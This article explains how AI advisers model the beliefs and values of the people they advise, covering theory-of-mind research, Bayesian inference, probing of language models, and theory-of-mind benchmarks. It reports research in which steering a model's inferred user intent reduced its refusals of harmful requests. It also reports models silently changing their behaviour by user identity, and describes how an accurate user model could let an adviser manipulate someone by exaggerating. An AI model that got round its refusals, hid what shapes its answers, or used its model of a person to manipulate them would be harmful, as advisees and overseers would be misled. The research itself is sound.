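# How AI advisers model the people they advise, and how accurate such models can be

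## What is an AI adviser's model of a person?

An AI adviser is a computer system that gives advice to a person, the advisee, who then makes the decision. *AI as IA* (Erler and Müller, 2025) lists several existing examples, including voice assistants on phones, decision support systems that help doctors make diagnoses, and "robo-advisors" that plan people's finances. Many people now also ask chatbots about jobs, friendships and relationships. Good advice depends on the person as well as the subject. A savings plan that suits someone who can wait out a bad year on the markets will not suit someone who needs the money in spring. An adviser therefore needs some representation of the advisee. Computer scientists call this a user model, meaning whatever a system holds about a particular person that shapes its answers.

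User models are much older than chatbots. *Mind Modeling* (Gena, 2026) traces them from hand-written rules through statistical methods to deep learning, and observes that most infer preferences or traits from behaviour, such as clicks or purchases. Those inferences are enough to recommend a film, but an adviser on weightier matters has to work out what a person believes and wants. Psychologists have studied that ability in experiments for nearly fifty years.

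### Theory of mind

Psychologists call this kind of model a "theory of mind", a term that comes from research on apes. Premack and Woodruff (1978) asked whether the chimpanzee has one, meaning whether it attributes mental states to itself and to others. They called it a theory because beliefs and purposes can't be observed directly, and because inferring them makes it possible to predict what others will do.

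The subject was Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee. She watched four short videotapes of a man in a cage trying to reach some bananas. In one tape the bananas hung from the ceiling, and in the other three they lay outside the bars. A box was in the way in two of those three, and in the last tape it was full of cement blocks. The trainer froze each tape near its end, gave Sarah two photographs, one of which showed a solution, and left the room while she chose. She picked the solution in 21 of 24 trials, and all three errors came on the problem with the cement blocks.

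Sarah may not have been thinking about the man's mind at all. She might have recognised a familiar sequence of events and completed it. Or she might have put herself in his place and picked what she would have done, which Premack and Woodruff call the empathy view. They tested this view by changing the actor. When the man on the tape was Keith, her favourite trainer, Sarah chose the photograph of a good outcome eight times out of eight. When it was Bill, for whom she showed no affection, she did so two times out of eight, and otherwise chose pictures of failures and mishaps, such as Bill on the floor with the cement blocks strewn over him. If she had only been imagining herself in the cage, she would have had no reason to treat the two men differently. But she could dislike Bill without having a view about what he knows. Premack and Woodruff tried to test for such a view with an adult and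 a small child attempting the same tasks, but the result was inconclusive. More than twenty years later, Call (2001) found that researchers still disagreed about whether chimpanzees attribute mental states or learn which cues matter in which situation. The same doubt applies to language models, since a right answer about someone's beliefs can also come from a familiar pattern in text.

Child psychology supplied a sharper test. Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith (1985), in *Does the autistic child have a “theory of mind”?*, used a puppet play that Wimmer and Perner had devised two years earlier. In the standard version, Sally puts a marble in a basket and goes away, and Anne moves it to a box while she is gone. The child has to say where Sally will look for it. The right answer is the basket, and the test works because Sally is mistaken. If she knew where the marble was, the child could predict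 where she would look from the marble's location alone, without considering what she believes. According to Leslie (1994), numerous studies show children passing by about age four. A child might fail merely because the story is hard to follow, so Debbie Zaitchik introduced a control task in 1990, which The Transmitter's *1985 paper on the theory of mind* describes. Sally takes a Polaroid of the object before Anne moves it, and the child has to say where the object will be in the picture. This story is about as difficult, but the child doesn't have to consider anyone's thoughts.

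Psychologists disagree about how people understand other minds. Cuzzolin (2026) describes the main positions in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*. According to "theory-theory", people use something like an informal science of the mind to form and test hypotheses about others. According to "simulation theory", they apply their own reasoning to the other person's beliefs and desires and see what follows. Cuzzolin proposes that a machine with no evidence about someone should begin with simulation, using its own way of thinking as a first guess. This is a sensible starting point, but an adviser that never moved beyond it would assume that everyone it advises thinks as it does.

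Premack and Woodruff did not address whether Sarah's theory was accurate or complete, because they thought those questions were too difficult for experiments at the time. Those questions are the important ones for an adviser, because a system that attributes the wrong beliefs to someone may well advise that person worse than one that attributes none.

### What an adviser has to model

Suppose a city is deciding whether to build a flood barrier, and an official who has a vote consults an AI adviser. The adviser knows that she opposes the barrier but not why. She may think the engineers' estimate of the flood risk is too high. Or she may accept the estimate but object to the cost, because the money would otherwise go to the city's schools.

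If a person objects to a flood barrier because she doubts the risk, she needs the flood records, the method behind the estimate and its margin of error. If she objects to the cost, that evidence only confirms a risk she already accepts, and a cheaper design or a comparison with what the same money would do for the schools would be more useful to her. An adviser that misjudges her objection will give her accurate information that has no bearing on her decision, and she might reasonably conclude that it was trying to talk her into the barrier.

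Her estimate of the flood risk is a belief about a fact, and an adviser needs to know such beliefs because evidence can correct them. Her concern for the schools is a value. No flood record could show it to be mistaken, and advice that ignored it would not suit her. *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The "Ideal Observer" Meets Artificial Intelligence* (Giubilini and Savulescu, 2017) illustrates this with people who ask for a good restaurant in the same street. Someone who cares about animals and someone who cares about fair wages may need different answers.

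Knowing which option a person favours does not reveal the values behind it. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that separated the two. The researchers measured 121 participants' values with a questionnaire, then presented eight everyday dilemmas, each with replies from three AI advisers. The first adviser recommended the option that the participant's values favoured and argued from those values. The second recommended the same option but argued from the competing value, for instance telling a devoted friend to go to a birthday party because it would be good for her reputation. The third argued from the participant's own values to the opposite option. When asked which adviser they would consult, participants chose the third 40% of the time, the first 31% and the second 29%. The researchers inferred the favoured option from the questionnaire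 and did not ask people what they would actually do, so some participants who chose the third adviser may have agreed with its recommendation. The preference also faded when participants chose advisers for new tasks. Even so, the result suggests that an adviser that knows only the official's vote could agree with her and still give reasons that mean little to her.

An adviser can also model disagreement, first of all among the people it advises. Suppose the official opposes the barrier because of the risk estimate, and a colleague opposes it because of the cost. They will vote the same way, but a cheaper design might win over only the colleague. An adviser to the whole council would miss this if it recorded only two votes against. Giubilini and Savulescu touch on this when they suggest that partners or close friends might share an adviser, so that it considers a vegetarian's wishes when her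 partner books a restaurant.

The advisee may also disagree with the adviser. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) mathematically models a professional adviser whose client may also consult a chatbot. The client estimates an unknown quantity by combining her prior belief with the recommendations she receives, giving more weight to those she considers more precise. The adviser takes this rule into account when choosing what to recommend. In a made-up example, the official puts the chance of a severe flood within thirty years at 10%, her adviser puts it at 30%, and she gives the adviser's figure a quarter of the weight, so she ends up at 15%. To bring her to 30%, the adviser would have to tell her 90%. An adviser that knows how much she discounts its advice can therefore manipulate her by exaggerating. The same knowledge gives an honest adviser a reason to find out why she trusts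 it so little and to show her how it reached its figure.

An adviser's model also includes the person's weaknesses. Giubilini and Savulescu say that people lack information or the time to use it, let intuition and emotion distort their judgement, and sometimes judge well but fail to act accordingly. Fear of an outcome, for example, makes people think it more probable than it is. The official may never have seen the latest survey of the river. She may be judging the risk by the last twenty years, which were dry, or she may have eleven minutes to read a two-hundred-page report. Each problem calls for a different kind of help, and a longer report would make the last one worse.

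One weakness a person can have is in how she handles advice. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) distinguishes two ways she can fail to benefit from a good adviser: she can take too little of its advice, or she can be unable to tell its good advice from its bad. The second can make her less accurate than the adviser alone. Suppose that the official alone answers 70% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly, that her adviser answers 80% correctly, and that their errors are independent. Both are right on 56% of the questions, she alone on 14%, and the adviser alone on 24%. If she always knew when to give way, she would get 94% right. If she gives way in a random half of their disagreements, she gets 75%.

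Help also uses some of a person's limited attention, because it interrupts her. *More Than Irrational* (2025) includes this in its model of an AI assistant. The assistant keeps a running estimate of the person's state of mind and cognitive limits, uses it to predict what she will do next, and weighs the benefit of stepping in against a penalty that is zero when it stays quiet. Such an adviser would point out a misread table only if it expected the official to miss the error and the error to matter.

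### Prediction and explanation

Much user modelling predicts what people will do without representing why, as a clerk who had sat through ten years of council meetings might predict an official's vote almost every time without knowing her reasons. Gena proposes that a system instead hold explicit hypotheses about a person's beliefs, goals and emotions, and revise them as evidence comes in. In her example, a robot checks on an elderly person who hesitates during a routine conversation and does not mention the day's medication. A conventional profile might record poor adherence. Gena's system would consider that the person might believe she has taken the medicine, be unsure, have forgotten, or be avoiding the subject. It would then politely ask whether she had taken it.

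Cuzzolin likewise thinks the main reason to give machines a theory of mind is explanation, since systems that only recognise patterns cannot give the reasoning behind what they predict. He adds that understanding people's minds might help in rare situations, where there are few examples of past behaviour, but he leaves this question open.

The difference matters when circumstances change. "She doubts the risk" and "she minds the cost" both predict that an official will vote against the flood barrier. But if the national government offers to pay for it, an official who minded only the cost no longer has an objection, while one who doubts the risk may well still vote no. An adviser tries to change something in a person's situation, usually what she knows, so it needs to predict how she will respond to things that have not happened yet.

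Prediction does have one clear advantage over explanation, because the vote will show whether a prediction was right and no single event does that for an explanation. Gena, who offers a framework but no experimental test of it, warns that a system of this kind may read too much into behaviour and be too confident in what it infers. Somebody who only wants to know whether the barrier will pass also doesn't need the reasons.

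### Written and implicit models

A user model may be a record that someone could read. In Gena's design, the system's memory contains entries of the form "the user believes such-and-such", and the system scores its confidence in its estimates from 0 to 1. The official could read the entry "the user doubts the flood estimate", with a confidence score of 0.7, and delete it.

A model may also be implicit, meaning that it isn't written down. A chatbot that has read forty messages from the official will answer the forty-first differently than it would answer a stranger, but its picture of her exists only in the internal states that the conversation produces. Fine-tuning, which means training a language model further on chosen text, can build a more lasting picture into the model's numerical parameters. Many systems combine explicit and implicit models, as when a chatbot saves notes about a user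 and then interprets them in light of everything else she has written.

A written model is easier to correct than an implicit one, but it contains only what someone thought to ask or record. An implicit model can capture a habit of mind that the official has never put into words. Because that habit isn't written down in the model either, she has no entry to delete when the model is wrong. If she asks the system to describe her, it will generate an answer that may not match what shapes its advice.

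### Proposals for AI advisers

Philosophers proposed advisers with this sort of knowledge well before chatbots became common. In *Moral enhancement and artificial intelligence*, Savulescu and Maslen (2015) imagined a system that would monitor physical and environmental influences on a person's moral decisions, alert her to her biases and advise her on what to do.

Giubilini and Savulescu developed the idea into their "artificial moral advisor". They based it on the philosopher Roderick Firth's "ideal observer", an imaginary judge who knows every non-moral fact, can consider them all at once, and is impartial, dispassionate and consistent. Their adviser would approximate these qualities but leave the values to the user. Since few people could state a moral theory on request, the software would ask users what they consider right in various circumstances, store the answers and derive rules from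 them. It would then rank the options by how well each followed the rules. Basic filters would stop it from advising anyone to kill or steal. The stored answers and rules are a written user model, which covers the user's values far more fully than their beliefs.

Lara and Deckers wanted an adviser that gives no verdicts. *Rage against the authority machines* describes their "Socratic" assistant as one that would supply relevant facts, point out loose concepts and logical inconsistencies, and detect biases, so that the user learns to reason better. It could do this without a list of the user's values, but it would need a fairly detailed picture of how she argues and where she goes wrong. Some advisory tasks are much harder than others. Erler and Müller note that warning a user that tiredness may impair her moral reasoning takes no superhuman intelligence, whereas the expert that Giubilini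 and Savulescu describe does seem to require it, at least in moral matters.

In *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself* (Giubilini, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024), Giubilini and Savulescu, writing with three others, criticise their own earlier design for relying on values the user has typed in. They argue that real values shift with experience and, citing Liu, Moore and colleagues, with the context of the decision. They propose iSAGE, a language model fine-tuned on a person's own writings and perhaps on records of her behaviour. It would infer her values, report its confidence and its grounds, and detect when the values changed. Nobody had built or tested such a system when they wrote. In their example, Alex cares about her family and takes a job with long hours and frequent travel. iSAGE detects from her calendar and email that she is visiting home less often, and suggests that career and success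 have come to matter more to her than family and loyalty. That may be right, but her calendar would look the same if she missed her parents as much as ever and needed the salary.

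## How can an adviser infer what a person believes and wants?

Most behavior, like Alex's calendar, fits more than one explanation. *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011) gives the example of Harold, who walks across campus to the library on a Sunday and finds the door locked. He probably wanted a book and thought the library was open. He might also have been almost sure it was closed, but needed the book badly enough to try anyway. If he turns up after hours holding a book due the next day, he probably knows the library is closed and has come to use the night drop box.

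An adviser can deal with this ambiguity explicitly by listing the possible explanations and calculating the probability of each. When a language model instead forms an implicit picture of the user, researchers have to examine its internal states to find out what it has inferred.

### Reasoning backwards from actions

Baker and colleagues call their method Bayesian theory of mind. It begins with a prediction of what someone would do if she had certain beliefs and wants. It then reverses the prediction with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities when new evidence arrives:

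P(mental state | action) ∝ P(action | mental state) × P(mental state)

The last term is the prior, the probability of the mental state before the person acted. The term before it is the likelihood, the probability that someone in that mental state would act as she did. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The adviser multiplies the two terms for each mental state on its list, then scales the results so they add up to 1.

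The adviser considers two reasons why the official might oppose the flood barrier. She may doubt the risk or mind the cost, and the adviser gives each reason a prior of 0.5. The official then asks the engineers to recheck their flood estimate. Suppose that she would do this with probability 0.6 if she doubts the risk and 0.2 if she minds the cost. Multiplying each of these probabilities by the prior gives 0.30 and 0.10, which add up to 0.40, so the probability that she doubts the risk rises to 0.30 / 0.40, or 0.75.

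The ratio between the likelihoods determines how much the evidence changes the result. Her vote against the barrier doesn't favor either reason, because it is equally likely under both, and an adviser that watched her vote no ten times would still give each reason a probability of 0.5. Later evidence can also cancel earlier evidence. If she then asked for a cheaper design, and the likelihoods for that request were 0.2 and 0.6, the adviser would return to 0.5 for each reason.

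In this example the adviser only has to choose between two reasons. Usually a person's beliefs and wants are both unknown, and an observer has to infer them together. Baker and colleagues tested this with animations of a hungry student looking for lunch. Korean, Lebanese and Mexican food trucks visit his campus, but there are only two parking spots. At first he can see the Korean truck, but a building hides the other spot. He walks past the Korean truck, looks round the corner, sees the Lebanese truck and goes back to the Korean one. People who watch this tend to conclude that he likes Mexican food best and had hoped to find the Mexican truck behind the building, although it never appears.

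The researchers' program reaches the same conclusion. It models the student as unsure what the hidden spot contains and revising his beliefs when he can see it. He loses a little reward with every step and gains a reward from eating that depends on the truck. The program tests seven possible rewards for each truck, which gives 343 sets of rewards, and combines these with a range of initial beliefs. For each combination, it calculates what such a student would probably do, and then it applies Bayes' rule to the path he took.

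Sixteen participants rated how much the student liked each truck and what he had expected to find. Their average ratings correlated with the program's at 0.90 for desires and 0.76 for beliefs, where 1 would be a perfect match. For a simpler version of the program, which assumed that the student knew where every truck was, the correlations were 0.67 for desires and only 0.11 for beliefs. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) reports similar figures for the full program across 73 scenarios. It also reports results for a rival program that used only the direction of movement and represented no mental states. The rival predicted people's ratings of beliefs about as well as the full program did, but was clearly worse at predicting their ratings of desires.

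Both studies measured agreement with human observers. The student was a shape moving across a grid, with no real beliefs that anyone could judge correctly or incorrectly. So the experiments support the idea that people reason about each other in roughly this way, but they don't show how often such reasoning is correct about a real person. The scenarios also suited the method. In five of the original animations, the student took a route that no combination of beliefs and desires could justify, because a shorter one would have served him better whatever he wanted. The program's predictions for those five were among its worst in 2011, and the 2017 analysis left them out.

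The program was better at inferring desires than beliefs in both studies. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum suggest this is because actions show desires more directly. When someone reaches for a glass, she shows that she wants a drink, but no movement shows as directly what she thinks is in the glass. An adviser may have the same difficulty with the official, whose vote shows what outcome she wants more plainly than what she believes about the river.

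Knowing what a person has seen helps an adviser infer what she believes. The 2017 version divides the prediction into three steps: what the person could perceive from where she was, what she would conclude from it given her earlier beliefs, and what she would then do. An observer can therefore predict her beliefs from what she has seen, as well as infer them from what she does. If the adviser knows that the official has never opened the latest survey of the river, it can expect her estimate to rest on older figures, even before she has done anything.

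Officials reveal their beliefs mostly by talking and writing, which the food-truck experiments did not cover. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024) begins to address this by linking ordinary statements about what someone believes to the goals, beliefs and plans that would explain that person's actions.

### How rational should the adviser assume people are?

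The worked example simply supposed the likelihoods of 0.6 and 0.2. An adviser could estimate them from records of what other officials did, if it had enough records. Otherwise it needs an assumption about how people choose. Baker and his co-authors use the Boltzmann rule, which takes its name from the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann:

P(action) ∝ exp(β × value of the action)

Here exp(x) means e (about 2.72) raised to the power x. An action's value is how well it serves the person's wants, given her beliefs. The probability that she takes an action rises exponentially with its value, but she sometimes takes a worse action over a better one. The number β sets how reliably she chooses well. When β is zero she chooses at random, and as it grows she comes closer to always choosing the best action.

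Suppose the official can ask for a recheck of the estimate, a cheaper design, or nothing. The recheck is worth 1.1 points more to her than either alternative if she doubts the risk, and the cheaper design is worth 1.1 points more if she minds the cost. With β at 1, she is about three times as likely to choose the best move as each of the others, since exp(1.1) is about 3. This gives the probabilities in the example, 0.6 for the best move and 0.2 for each of the other two.

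The adviser's conclusion depends heavily on β. If the adviser sets β to 2, the best move becomes nine times as likely as each alternative, and the same request for a recheck raises the probability that the official doubts the risk from 0.5 to 0.9. If β is 0, the adviser learns nothing from the request, and the probability stays at 0.5. An adviser that overestimates how carefully the official chooses her words will infer too much from a casual question.

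In the food-truck studies, the researchers chose the value of β that best fitted the participants' ratings, which was 1.0 in 2011 and 2.5 in 2017. Those values reflect how rational the observers seemed to expect the student to be, so an adviser can't apply them to a particular official. The rule also assumes that errors are random and that worse errors are less likely. Someone who always judges flood risk by the last few dry years makes the same error every time, so the adviser needs a different model of how she reasons.

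### Keeping several hypotheses open

The calculation so far uses one or two actions, but an adviser may know someone for years. Gena proposes a framework called "mind modelling", which repeats the inference in a continuous cycle. The system converts raw observations, such as words, gaze or hesitation, into evidence, uses it to revise its hypotheses about the user's mental states, and then acts on those hypotheses. The user's response becomes new evidence. In the medication example from the previous section, the robot's polite question therefore also helps it find out which of its explanations is right.

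Gena would record the official's habits, such as voting against large building projects, but treat them as evidence of what the official believes and wants. Her framework also stores the system's own state separately from its hypotheses about the user. An adviser could therefore put the chance of a severe flood at 30% while recording that the official puts it at 10%. Gena mostly leaves it to the system's builders to decide how it should revise its hypotheses, although her own planned version uses Bayesian updating for its memory of past conversations.

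*Know You Before You Speak* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system, PUMA. In the paper's example, a user writes that she has been taking a new medication for two weeks. She may be anxious about side effects, pleased with her progress or thinking of stopping, and each calls for a different reply. At every turn, PUMA predicts how its last reply will have changed the user's state of mind, compares that prediction with what she writes next, and revises its estimate. It also uses its errors to adjust its general assumptions about how people's states of mind change and how people express them.

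PUMA then scores each possible next move on how much uncertainty about the user it would probably leave and how far her likely response would be from the responses the system prefers. It chooses the move with the lowest total. The researchers tested PUMA on healthcare counselling conversations labelled with the users' hidden states, and found that it produced better results over long conversations than other methods did.

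The uncertainty part of the score gives an adviser a reason to ask questions before it advises. Suppose the flood adviser, which now puts the probability that the official doubts the risk at 0.75, asks her whether she would support the barrier if the national government paid for it. Assume she would say yes with probability 0.9 if she minds the cost and 0.2 if she doubts the risk. A yes would lower the probability that she doubts the risk to 0.40, and a no would raise it to 0.96. Asking how she intends to vote would leave it at 0.75.

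The other part of the score is more troubling in an adviser. A counselling system may reasonably prefer signs that a patient is ready to change a harmful habit. But if the flood adviser's preferred response were a promise to vote for the barrier, the same calculation would favour whichever reply was most likely to get the official to make that promise. An accurate model of her would then make the adviser better at persuading her, whether or not the barrier was a good idea.

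### Reading a language model's internal states

Most people who ask an AI system for advice use a chatbot that keeps no such table of hypotheses. Its language model turns text into long lists of numbers and processes them through a series of layers to produce the next word. In Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small model whose parameters anyone can download, each list contains 4,096 numbers. If the model has inferred something about the user, that inference must be encoded somewhere in these numbers.

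Researchers can test whether a language model infers something about a user, such as education, with a simple statistical classifier called a probe. They collect conversations with users whose education they know or have specified, and record the model's internal state, a list of numbers, at the end of each one. They then find a weighted sum of those numbers that separates users with one level of education from users with another, and try it on conversations that the probe has not seen. If it still works, the internal state contains information about education. The model may never use that information, so researchers also test whether changing it affects the model's answers. The weights define a direction in the space of possible states, and researchers shift the state along that direction, which they call steering, to see whether the answers change.

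In *What Kind of User Are You?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues found directions of this kind for a user's gender, age, education and socioeconomic status in several open chatbots. In 2024 the same team had built TalkTuner, a dashboard beside the chat window. It showed users what the probes detected about them inside LLaMa2Chat-13B, a chatbot now several generations old, and let them change this previously hidden, implicit model.

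None of the traits in that follow-up study is a belief or a want. A chatbot might guess the official's politics from her age and income, but that would be stereotyping, and it would not show why she opposes the barrier.

Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, looked for something closer to a want, which is what a person hopes to get by sending a message. In his experiment, users share something they have made, such as a birdhouse. Some want the chatbot to recognise the achievement, and others want criticism. The two kinds of message end in identical words and differ only in the sentence before them. A probe distinguished them perfectly in six language models, even with phrasings absent from its training data, while a word-counting classifier did no better than chance. In a harder version, users never stated their wish, but mentioned that the object was a birthday present for their mother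 or was going into their portfolio. The probe was still right 87% to 95% of the time, compared with 65% for the word-counting classifier.

The replies often didn't reflect what the probe had found. Qwen2.5-3B, one of the smaller models, respected the wish for recognition only 65% of the time and otherwise offered unrequested feedback. When Kwon steered its internal state along a direction related to the probe's, the figure rose to 98%. Three of the six models had a clear gap of this kind, while the other three mostly respected the wish without steering. At full strength, however, steering could override an explicit request for criticism. A chatbot's clumsy reply is therefore poor evidence that it failed to detect what the user wanted. An adviser might detect that the official sent her speech for proofreading and still argue with its content.

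### Belief Self-Distillation

The labels used to train a probe should record the chatbot's estimate of the user, because that estimate shapes its advice even when it is wrong. If the chatbot mistakes a wealthy user for a poor one, a probe trained on her true income has the wrong label. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (Holmov, Huang and colleagues, 2026) therefore takes its labels from the language model itself.

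They first give the model a conversation and ask it multiple-choice questions about the user, such as whether her income is low, middle or high. They record the probability it gives to each answer, and average over different wordings and orders of the options. Of the thirteen attributes, five are social, such as gender, continent and political orientation. The other eight include the user's intent, trust in AI, emotional state and the kind of evidence she prefers.

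The next stage uses two copies of the same model. One copy, the teacher, reads the conversation, and the researchers compress its internal state at one layer into 128 numbers. The other copy, the student, receives only a question about the user. The researchers transform the 128 numbers and add them to the student's internal state. They adjust the compression and the transformation, but not the model's own parameters, until the student gives the same answers as the original model did after reading the conversation. Because the student has no other information about the user, whatever it gets right must have come through those 128 numbers.

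Holmov and colleagues applied the method to three models with seven or eight billion parameters each, using about 58,000 real conversations and adversarial prompts. Probes on the 128 numbers predicted the models' most probable answers about the user 75% to 77% of the time. Accuracy was 79% or 80% for probes on the full internal states, which were 32 times as long, and about 40% for probes on random numbers. The 128 numbers therefore kept most of what a simple probe could find in the full states.

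Steering through the 128 numbers also worked much better for changing the model's view of the user. In Llama-3.1-8B, it changed the targeted answer (for instance, from male to female) 78% of the time, compared with 21% for ordinary steering of the full internal state. The gap was smaller in the other two models.

The average of all the user vectors suggests what kind of user these models assume by default when they have little information. It corresponds to a man from Europe with a middle income, no political leaning and good intentions, though the models were confident only about the intentions. An adviser that started from this default would need to revise it for many of the people it advises.

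The most consequential finding is that Llama-3.1-8B refused fewer harmful requests when the researchers shifted its estimate of the user's intent from adversarial towards benign. It normally refused 98% of the requests, but after the shift it refused 62% of the same requests. Some of that drop came from simply disturbing the model's internal state, because random changes of the same size lowered refusals to 87%, as did changing the user's inferred gender. The remaining 25 percentage points are good evidence that the model's view of the person affects what it will do for her.

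Intent was also hard to separate from other attributes. The directions for good intentions, trust in AI, tolerance of its errors and a friendly style of conversation were almost the same in all three models. The models therefore represent a user who doubts what an AI system tells her similarly to one who means harm. The official might shift her adviser's representation of her toward bad intent just by challenging its figures. Holmov and colleagues did not test whether such a shift would make an adviser less helpful with ordinary requests.

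All of this describes what the language model infers about the user, without showing that the inference is true. The method also finds only what the researchers ask about. None of the thirteen attributes is a belief about a particular subject, so the method could not reveal whether the official doubts the flood risk unless someone added that question.

### What the advisee can inspect and correct

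With an explicit model, the official can dispute the reasoning as well as the conclusion. Suppose her adviser shows her the entry "doubts the risk, 0.75" and explains that it is based on her request for a recheck. She might reply that she asks for a recheck on every large project. The request would then be equally likely whichever of the two reasons she had, and the probability would return to 0.5. She might also say that she has a third reason, for example that the barrier would cut a neighbourhood off from the river. The calculation could not have produced this reason, because it divides all the probability among the reasons already on its list.

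Correcting the record does not guarantee better advice. If a language model writes the replies, as in PUMA, it uses the user's latest message as well as the recorded estimate, and it may infer something from the message that the record leaves out. The official could delete "doubts the risk" and still receive flood statistics if the model infers the same doubt from the message.

She may not be able to find such hidden inferences by reading the adviser's written reasoning. In *User awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues ran Anthropic's Claude models on the same tasks under 280 user identities, which the models could see from an email address and a short note in memory. With well-known AI researchers, the models became slightly less confident in predictions of their own behaviour, by 1.4 percentage points on average. Some individual effects were larger. Claude was 7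 points less likely to treat borderline requests as suspicious when they came from Amanda Askell, who leads the training of its character, and 14 points more likely when they came from the linguist Emily Bender. Yet the reasoning mentioned a recognisable user in only 118 of 14,066 trials. The true number may be higher, because only summaries of the reasoning were available, but the newest GPT and Claude models in a wider comparison also hardly ever mentioned the user.

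Inspecting an implicit model properly requires access to the chatbot's internal states. For most commercial chatbots, only the company has that access, so users depend on it to build a dashboard and choose what the dashboard shows. In *Predictive Concept Decoders*, Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to answer questions about a language model by reading a compressed version of its internal states. Such tools might one day let users ask their own questions instead of picking from a fixed list of traits.

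A dashboard can also be wrong, either because the chatbot misjudged the official or because the probe misread the chatbot. The official can easily see that "low income" is false, but she can't tell which of the two caused the error. If it was the probe, there is nothing in the chatbot to correct. Probes trained on artificial data are more likely to misread the chatbot. Holmov and colleagues trained probes on conversations that began with statements such as "I don't have much money". On a scale where 1 is perfect, these probes scored 0.98 or 0.99 on similar conversations but only about 0.4 on natural ones, not far above chance.

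Her corrections may have side effects too. When the researchers changed one attribute in Llama-3.1-8B, the model's answers about the other twelve changed 37% of the time on average. If the official corrected the chatbot's estimate of her income, its estimate of her politics might also change. With an explicit record, she can change one entry and check that the others haven't changed.

People seem willing to look at what a system has inferred about them. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) had 18 ChatGPT users judge 215 inferences about themselves. The users were usually curious, and felt uncomfortable when an inference misrepresented them. That is a reason to let users correct the inferences, but the refusal experiment is a reason for some limits. A user who could set her own inferred intent to "benign" could get help with harmful requests that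 the chatbot would otherwise refuse, so a company might sensibly show her that entry without letting her edit it.

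## Do theory-of-mind tests show that a model understands its user?

Few people can inspect the internal states of a commercial chatbot, so the usual evidence about how well it understands other minds is a test score. Most of the tests are based on the story of Sally and Anne. A language model reads a short story in which someone misses an event, then answers a question about what that person believes. The best models now do well on simple versions, but this may be weak evidence of how they would handle the flood official. A model can reach the right answer without understanding the person in the story, and the story already supplies much of what an adviser would have to work out.

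### Shortcuts through a story

The dispute about these scores began in 2023, when the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that recent language models solved false-belief stories about as often as young children do. Tomer Ullman soon responded by testing a model on slightly altered stories. In one, a bag has a misleading label but transparent sides, so the character can see what it holds. The model still predicted that she would believe the label. In 2024 James Strachan and colleagues compared language models with people on a wider set of tests. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, did at least as well as people on false beliefs and indirect requests, but was worse at noticing when a character had accidentally made a tactless remark.

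More stories of the same kind could not settle the question. Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Sally-Anne* that models may have been trained on similar stories, and may answer from a story's structure and wording without using what it reveals about anyone's mind.

Complicated stories can also allow shortcuts. Many tests use nested beliefs, meaning what one person thinks another person believes. Suppose the official and a colleague attend the same briefing, where the engineers put the chance of a severe flood at 30%. If the question is what the official thinks her colleague believes the engineers' figure is, anyone who remembers the briefing can answer 30% without considering what each person knows. Now suppose the official later reads, alone, that the engineers have revised the figure to 20%. She believes it is 20% but thinks her colleague still believes it is 30%,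 so the answer depends on who saw the revision.

You, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Belief Nesting*, turn this difference into a measure. For a question with k layers, they take each opening part of the chain (what the official believes, then what she thinks her colleague believes) and find the latest event that settles it. The question's effective order, r, is the number of different events they find:

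r = |{s₁, …, s_k}| ≤ k

Here s₁ is the event that settles the outermost layer, and s_k is the event that settles the whole chain. With the briefing alone, one event settles both layers and r is 1, while the private revision raises r to 2.

The researchers applied this measure to the hardest questions in three published tests. Only 36.2% of these questions in ToMi, 6.6% in ExploreToM and 2.5% in Hi-ToM needed a different event for each layer. In Hi-ToM, the answers to 85% of the four-layer questions also matched either the answer to a shallower question or the object's real location. A model could score well on such questions while ignoring most of the people in them.

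You and colleagues then wrote a test whose main questions all require a different event for each layer. They gave it to four recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. When the models had to answer immediately, their average accuracy fell from 73.5% with one layer to 44.6% with two and 20.0% with four. GPT-6 Sol did best, at 92.0%, 62.0% and 32.5%. With extended thinking, the four-layer average was much higher, at 60.5% on the prose versions of the stories. People also found the test hard. In a small pilot, participants who couldn't reread the stories answered a third of the questions correctly, and about 9% of those with four or five layers. So the test gives no reason to think that models are worse at this than people, but it makes high scores on the older tests much less impressive.

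An adviser could easily make the same errors. In the two open models the researchers examined most closely, most wrong answers to two-layer questions gave the last-named person's own belief. Asked what the official thinks her colleague believes, a model that made this error would report what the colleague really believes and miss that the official is mistaken about that belief.

Accuracy rose when the researchers divided the work between a model and an ordinary program. The model read each story once and wrote down who had witnessed each event and who knew that those people had witnessed it. The program then looked up the answers. With extended thinking, this raised the four-layer average from 60.5% to 83.2%. The result gives some support to keeping a written user model, although the stories contained only definite beliefs, with no degrees of confidence.

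A model can also answer a test question correctly while misunderstanding what the characters believe. *OmniToM* (Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Alice puts a ball in a box, Bob leaves, and Alice moves the ball to a basket. A model correctly answers that Bob will look in the box, but gets wrong what Bob thinks Alice believes. The researchers therefore had models list the relevant beliefs of every character in 895 stories. The best model scored 61.63% on a measure that penalises both missed and invented beliefs. Models were up to 85.95% accurate when they only had to classify beliefs already listed for them. Their main difficulty was working out which facts each character had access to. However, a language model also wrote the reference lists, after the researchers had compared its work with human annotations of 21 stories. Some of the lost marks may therefore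 reflect disagreement between models.

### When the mistaken person is the user

Sally is a character the model reads about, but an adviser has to deal with its user's mistaken beliefs, which models handle less well. In *Belief in the Machine*, Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models separate what someone believes from what is true. In one task, a user writes "I believe that", followed by a claim, and then asks whether she believes it. The right answer is yes, whether or not the claim is true.

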